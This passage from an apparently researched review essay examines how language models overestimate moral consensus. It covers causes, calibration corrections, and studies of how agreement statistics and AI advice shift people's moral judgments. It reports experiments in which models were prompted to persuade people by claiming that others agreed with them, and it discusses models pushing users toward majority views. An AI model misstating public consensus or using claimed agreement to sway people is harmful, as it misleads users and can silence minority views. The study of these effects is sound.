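| Helping a dying parent end their life | −2.5 | 70 | 90 | +20 |
| Leaving a cart in a parking space | −0.95 | 95 | 65 | −30 |

The average consensus gap across the two acts is −5 points, which on its own would suggest that the model slightly underestimates agreement. Testing mostly grave acts would show that it overestimates agreement. The direction of the average error would depend on which acts were tested, even though the model makes the same mistake each time.

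Models might overstate agreement because they confuse moral judgments with facts about the public, but no published test of this has turned up. The nearest evidence comes from the crime-reporting study, where all six main models predicted that people report serious crimes more often than minor ones. Earlier research on people found the same tendency, so this prediction isn't a sign of confusion. The models also gave different answers about what is right and what people do, so they don't always confuse the two.

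Data from Dillion and colleagues might be enough for a first check. For each scenario, researchers could calculate the share of people who rated the act below zero and those people's average rating. If a model's estimates of the share mix up these two quantities, then among acts with the same observed share, the estimates should be too high for acts that condemners rate harshly and too low for acts they rate mildly. However, the prompt in that study called for the probability of each rating from −4 to 4, which separates how many people condemn an act from how strongly they condemn it. Simply asking what percentage of people would call the act wrong may be more likely to produce the error.

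A new experiment could compare grave and trivial acts that about 70 percent of people condemn, and do the same for acts that about 95 percent condemn. If a model is estimating how many people condemn an act, rather than how serious the act is, it should give nearly the same estimate for grave and trivial acts that equal shares of people condemn. The other causes don't predict a difference between grave and trivial acts, unless the model's verdict or its training text also depends on how serious the act is.

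### A written record with more norms than dissent

People may write that something is wrong more often than they write that they don't mind it. For example, an advice columnist might write that reading a partner's messages is wrong, while readers who disagree write nothing. A model trained on such text would then estimate more agreement than a survey would find.

Suppose 60 percent of people condemn an act, and each of them is three times as likely to write about it as someone who accepts it. The share of written opinions that condemn the act is:

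*(0.60 × 3) / (0.60 × 3 + 0.40 × 1) = 82 percent*

A model that used this as its estimate of public opinion would overestimate by 22 points, even with no verdict of its own and no post-training.

The US states example shows that a model's stated probabilities can follow the frequency of words in web text. That may be harmless for naming states, but it would be a problem for moral opinions if people on one side write more. However, models can also learn from the many polls in their training data, and a single poll report may be more informative about public opinion than a thousand advice columns.

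The written record may also exaggerate disagreement, since people argue at length about abortion and rarely about whether murder is wrong. On a contested subject, both sides may write a lot, and a small minority that writes constantly could seem larger than it is. The written record would therefore lead a model to overestimate agreement with a norm only where people who support the norm write more than people who don't.

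Cross-country research gives some indirect evidence about the effects of uneven text. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates with survey averages for 150 everyday scenarios. After correction for sampling noise in the survey, the models' estimates varied between societies only 47 to 54 percent as much as the survey averages did. A model might apply the norms of a few societies too widely if their text dominates its training data, but it might also guess near the overall average when it has little data about a society. The study compared societies, so it doesn't show whether norms are expressed more often than dissent within any of them.

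Dolan reports that models overestimated moral concern in Western countries and underestimated it elsewhere. A written record that overstates every norm could explain the overestimates, but not the underestimates.

Models could overstate agreement more as they learn from text that other models wrote. Skobelev and colleagues cite experiments in which repeated training on model-written text removed rare cases from the data. If unpopular moral views disappear in the same way, later models would be trained on text with less dissent. This is a prediction, because the experiments didn't measure models' estimates of moral agreement.

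Researchers could begin with an open model whose training text is public. For a few hundred acts, they would count the passages that condemn the act and the passages that defend it, and survey people about the same acts. If the model's estimates of how many people condemn each act follow the text even where the survey disagrees, the written record is a likely cause of the error. To confirm this, they would need to change the text, for example by training copies of a small model on invented customs, with the same poll result in every copy but a different ratio of condemning to defending passages. If the estimates rise with that ratio, the model is inferring what people think from what they write.

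## Can the estimate be corrected, and does it matter if it is wrong?

Researchers can correct a model's estimates if its errors follow a pattern that also holds for new questions. In one large test, correction made most estimates of survey answers more accurate, though the gain was small when models stated the percentage directly. The errors that remain could affect what people think. In a recent experiment, people who learned that most others disagreed with them about a moral dilemma had second thoughts more than three times as often as people who learned that most agreed. No experiment seems to have tested this with a percentage from a model.

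### Recalibrating a stated share

Suppose a model exaggerates every majority in the same proportion. If *p* is the observed share and *s* is the stated share, then:

*s = 50 + k(p − 50)*

When *k* is 1, the estimates are accurate, and when it is above 1, they overstate the majority. With a hypothetical *k* of 1.4, the model states an observed 70 percent as 78 percent. To undo the error, divide the distance from 50 by *k*:

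*p = 50 + (s − 50)/k*

Here the distance is 28 points, and 28/1.4 is 20, which gives 70 percent again. In practice, researchers would have to estimate *k*:

1. Survey the population of interest about a set of acts.
2. Ask the model what share of that population condemns each act, with the same wording and answer options.
3. Find the *k* that fits best. Observed shares of 35, 60 and 80 percent with stated shares of 29, 64 and 92 percent would give 1.4.
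4. Test the correction on surveyed acts that played no part in the fitting.
5. Apply it to new acts. A stated share of 85 percent becomes 75 percent.

A straight line can't be right for every act. With a *k* of 1.4, the model would have to state an observed 90 percent as 106 percent. And if the model correctly says that 99 percent of people condemn a murder, the correction lowers the figure to 85 percent, which implies a sizable minority that doesn't exist. A curve keeps the model's estimates below 100 percent and makes the second error smaller. If the model multiplies the log odds, log(*p*/(100 − *p*)), by 1.4, the correction lowers a stated 99 percent only to about 96.

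Errors also scatter randomly around any fitted line or curve. Suppose the observed shares average 50 percent with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the model adds random errors with the same standard deviation to its systematic exaggeration. Some of its high estimates are then high by chance, so if it states 78 percent for an act, the best linear estimate of the observed share is about 63 percent, not 70. Researchers can allow for this by fitting a line that predicts the observed share from the stated one, instead of inverting the line above.

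The line also doesn't account for the model's own verdict. Suppose the model adds 10 points to its estimate of how many people share its verdict, and it condemns an act that 40 percent of people condemn. Its estimate is 50 + 1.4 × (−10) + 10 = 46 percent, which the correction changes to 47, further from the true 40. The calibration acts should therefore include some on which the model sides with the minority.

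A correction for one population can make estimates less accurate for another. If *k* is 1.4 in country A but 0.7 in country B, the model estimates 64 percent in B when the observed figure is 70 percent. Dividing by A's *k* gives 60 percent, so the error grows from 6 points to 10. Opinions also change, so even a good correction needs new survey data from time to time.

### A test on three surveys

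Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tested a more flexible version of this idea on 15 models. They used 92 questions from a global survey about science and health, a set of American opinion polls, and the World Values Survey. For each answer option, they fitted a regression to predict the observed share from the model's share. They then rescaled the predictions to add up to 100 percent and tested them on questions not used to fit the regression.

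Each estimate received a score from 0 to 100, based on earth mover's distance, where 100 is a perfect match. The correction raised the score in 94.8 percent of the combinations of survey, model and method, and the average gain was 16.3 points. The table shows the averages for the five main models when the prompt didn't describe a demographic group.

| Method | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
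| Repeated sampling | 64.0 | 84.6 |
| One answer to each of five rewordings | 64.1 | 84.6 |
| Direct estimation | 80.1 | 85.1 |

Most of the headline gain therefore came from correcting methods that don't involve asking the model for shares. Direct estimation gained only 5 points, and much of that came from one small model, OLMo-2-7B, whose score rose from 70.6 to 83.8. The other four models gained about 3 points on average. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a simple correction may help newer ones even less.

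The World Values Survey is the most relevant of the three to moral questions, but its results call for more caution. Direct estimates improved from 74.6 to 81.1 on average. But after correction, nine of the 15 combinations of model and method in the main results had exactly the same score, 80.3. Different models and methods are unlikely to produce identical scores unless the regression returned the same answer whatever the model had said. A regression that predicts one constant for every option gives each option an equal share after rescaling. If that happened, the correction replaced these estimates with equal shares instead of improving them. The test set also had only four questions, a tenth of the 40.

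Predicting an equal split on every question can be more accurate on average than a bad estimate, but it is useless for finding out how much people agree because it removes real majorities along with overstated ones. Researchers testing a correction for moral agreement should check that the corrected estimates still distinguish acts that nearly everyone condemns from acts that divide people.

Kambhatla and colleagues also found that one to ten examples were usually enough to fit the regression, where an example is one group's full set of answers to one question. Correction would therefore need little data, but we would expect the same result if the regression mostly pulls estimates toward the middle.

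The correction improved the estimates for some groups and worsened them for others. In the science and health survey, the average score of the five models' direct estimates rose from 80.6 to 89.4 for Western Africa but fell from 86.2 to 84.1 for Northern Europe. The regression was fitted to all groups together, so it improved the poor estimates but made some of the good ones slightly worse.

Correcting each question separately does not determine how answers to different questions are related. If 60 percent of people condemn one act and 60 percent condemn another, the share condemning both could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) simulated respondents to American surveys and found that the simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated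 as real people's. On one survey, the correlations for the two open models were still 1.5 and 2.4 times as strong as real people's after the researchers had matched the overall answers to the real totals. A simulated public can therefore have the right majority on every question and still contain too many people who hold all the majority views or none of them.

### Correcting the answers instead

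Russo and colleagues tried to correct the models' own moral verdicts on their Reddit dilemmas with a method called Dynamic Moral Profiling, which relies on the reasons people gave. They counted how often commenters appealed to each of the 60 values. They then fitted a separate Dirichlet distribution to the frequencies for each topic, such as family or money. A Dirichlet distribution generates sets of proportions that vary around a given average.

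For each dilemma, the method builds a profile by drawing a few values, based on their frequencies in the dilemma's topic, and giving each one a weight. One profile might put half the weight on honesty, 30 percent on care and 20 percent on autonomy. The method then prompts the model to judge the dilemma with that profile in mind. It repeats this for as many profiles as there were human judgments of the dilemma, and the share of "acceptable" answers becomes the model's distribution.

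The average difference from the commenters' share fell to 8 points, from 22 when several models were pooled, which the paper reports as a 64.3 percent improvement. The models' ten most-mentioned values also fell from 81.6 to 51.3 percent of all their mentions. Profiles built from the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what moral judgments are about, did not bring the models' verdicts closer to people's, so the detail in the 60 values seems to matter.

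On dilemmas with low consensus, the reported difference fell from 31 points to 5. That is smaller than expected even for a perfect model, which chance alone would put about 7 points off on an evenly divided dilemma. The profiles might have been spread more evenly than independent draws would be, but the figure needs replication. The value frequencies also came from all the human explanations in the dataset, including those for the dilemmas in the test.

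The method requires someone to collect many written reasons from the population of interest, identify the values in them, and sort the dilemmas by topic. Reddit supplied all of this for everyday conflicts, but there is no comparable collection for most countries or for most other kinds of moral question.

The profiles change only the model's verdicts, so a user who asks what percentage of people would find an act acceptable gets the same estimate as before. One could ask for 32 verdicts with 32 profiles and report the split as an estimate of public opinion, but Russo and colleagues didn't compare this with asking the model for the percentage directly.

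### How people react to a split

The best evidence on how statistics about agreement affect moral judgment comes from *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. The 2,159 participants each read two Reddit dilemmas, gave a verdict on who was at fault, and rated their confidence. Some then saw what percentage of the forum's users agreed and disagreed with them, drawn as 100 colored figures. Others saw how certain each side had sounded, both kinds of information, or neither. Everyone then gave a verdict and a confidence rating again, without having seen any arguments.

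The researchers counted a judgment as weakened if the participant switched verdicts or became less confident, and as strengthened if the participant kept the same verdict and became more confident. Participants who started at the top of the confidence scale could not be counted as strengthened.

| Information shown | Judgments weakened (%) | Judgments strengthened (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 8.6 |
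| How users split | 15.9 | 25.9 |
| How certain each side was | 10.6 | 25.6 |
| Both | 12.1 | 20.9 |

Participants who saw only the split weakened their views 27.3 percent of the time when they were in the minority, compared with 7.9 percent when they were in the majority. One participant wrote that the nearly even split had left them "a little uncertain either way". Others said they didn't care what strangers thought.

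The size of the split mattered too. The paper's regression for this condition has a coefficient of 4.52 on the share of users who disagreed, so each extra 8 percentage points of disagreement went with about 1.4 times the odds of weakening. As a rough illustration, suppose people actually split 70 to 30 and a model with a *k* of 1.4 reports 78 to 22. Starting from the average rates above, the minority's chance of weakening would rise from about 27 to 35 percent, and the majority's would fall from about 8 to 6 percent. Overstating the consensus would therefore push both sides toward the majority view.

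If the error instead comes from the model overstating support for its own verdict, users who disagree with the model become less sure and users who agree become more sure, even when that verdict is the minority view.

These calculations go beyond what the experiment directly supports. Because assignment was random, we can conclude that seeing the split changed people's judgments. But participants chose their own verdicts, so those who saw more disagreement with their verdict may have differed in other ways. The study measured only immediate reactions, and it didn't establish whether the revised judgments were better.

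If a model's answer refers to "most people" without a figure, readers have to guess how large the majority is. In *The Language of Doubt Impacts Consensus Judgements*, Hew, Rottman and Horne (2025) gave participants factual and moral claims along with the percentage of the public that agreed, taken from sources such as the Pew Research Center. Participants said what they believed and then judged whether there was a consensus. Their judgments depended on both the percentage and whether they already believed the claim. Prior beliefs made little difference when the question was instead whether consensus was *lacking*. The published abstract doesn't include the number of participants or the size of these effects.

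If people read their own views into a consensus even when they can see the percentage, they are probably even more likely to do so when told only that "most people agree." Correcting the estimate doesn't help the user if the model then reports it only as "most people."

### When the claim comes from a model

We can only infer from these human studies how people would likely respond to a model's claim that most people agree, because the experiments with AI have tested other kinds of influence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) came closest. In its experiments, models tried to change the minds of 76,977 British adults on political issues. One of eight prompts, assigned at random, told the model to show that other people agreed with its position.

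The most persuasive prompt, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions 2.29 points further on a 100-point scale than a basic instruction to be persuasive. The next-best prompt added 1.37 points, so the prompt to appeal to what others think added at most that much. Such appeals might matter more for moral questions, where there are fewer facts to supply. But conversations with the basic prompt already moved people by 8.34 points, and the models could mention public opinion in those too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of claiming a consensus, let alone a false one.

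Other experiments show that a model's own verdict can sway people. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five changed what people thought was right, even when it came without an argument. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) used dilemmas of the same type to compare the influence of a supposed AI with that of six actors who all agreed. Both the AI and the actors gave answers that people don't normally give. The researchers report that the AI swayed participants about as much as the actors did when it explained its answers, and less when it didn't.

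That comparison is hard to interpret. The paper measures conformity as distance from answers based on an uninfluenced control group, but it treats a *smaller* distance as more conformity with answers chosen to contradict that group. The AI also stated its own view and made no claim about what the public thinks.

Agreement among several AI agents can also create social pressure. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), 94 participants discussed social issues with one, three or five agents. They felt more pressure to go along with the majority when talking with a group of agents than with a single agent. A user who asks three chatbots a moral question might take their agreement as a sign of what people think, even if none of them mentions other people.

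A simple experiment could address the open question of how much the error matters. Participants would judge a moral dilemma and then be randomly assigned to one of three groups. A chatbot would tell the first group the surveyed share of people who agree with them and the second group a share 15 points higher. The third group would see the surveyed share attributed to a poll. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the error, and comparing the first and third would show whether people trust a percentage less when it comes from a model.

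### Is a modest error harmless?

Many errors in the estimate won't change what anyone does. Someone considering a crude joke for a wedding toast should drop it whether 70 or 78 percent of the guests would object. An error of 8 points is also within the margin of error of a poll of 100 people. Most users would otherwise rely on their own guess, and on the opinion surveys of Meister and colleagues, crowd workers' guesses were somewhat less accurate than GPT-4's. A majority also doesn't settle whether an act is wrong, so a user who wants to think the question through doesn't need the exact percentage.

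The same kind of error is larger relative to the size of the minority. With a *k* of 1.4, a model states an 80 percent majority as 92 percent, which reduces the minority from 20 percent to 8 percent. Suppose a manager is planning something that 20 percent of people find wrong and asks a model whether anyone on a team of ten would object. If the team members are like a random sample of the public, there is an 11 percent chance that none of them would object. The model's estimate implies a 43 percent chance. The manager may go ahead without asking anyone, and an employee who objects may stay quiet after getting the same estimate from the model.

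Friends who misjudge public opinion make different mistakes, which partly cancel out across a society, but a popular model repeats the same mistake to everyone who asks. If people with an unpopular view then become less willing to express it, later surveys and training text will contain less of it.

The argument that overestimating agreement is harmless is convincing for users who only need to know which side is larger, but weak for those whose decision depends on how many people disagree. It would help these users if the model gave a percentage, named the population it refers to, and explained why some people take the other side. Russo and colleagues suggest setting out several moral perspectives in a single reply. If the model estimates that one person in twelve objects when one in five does, a manager who has read the reasons can still take the objection seriously.
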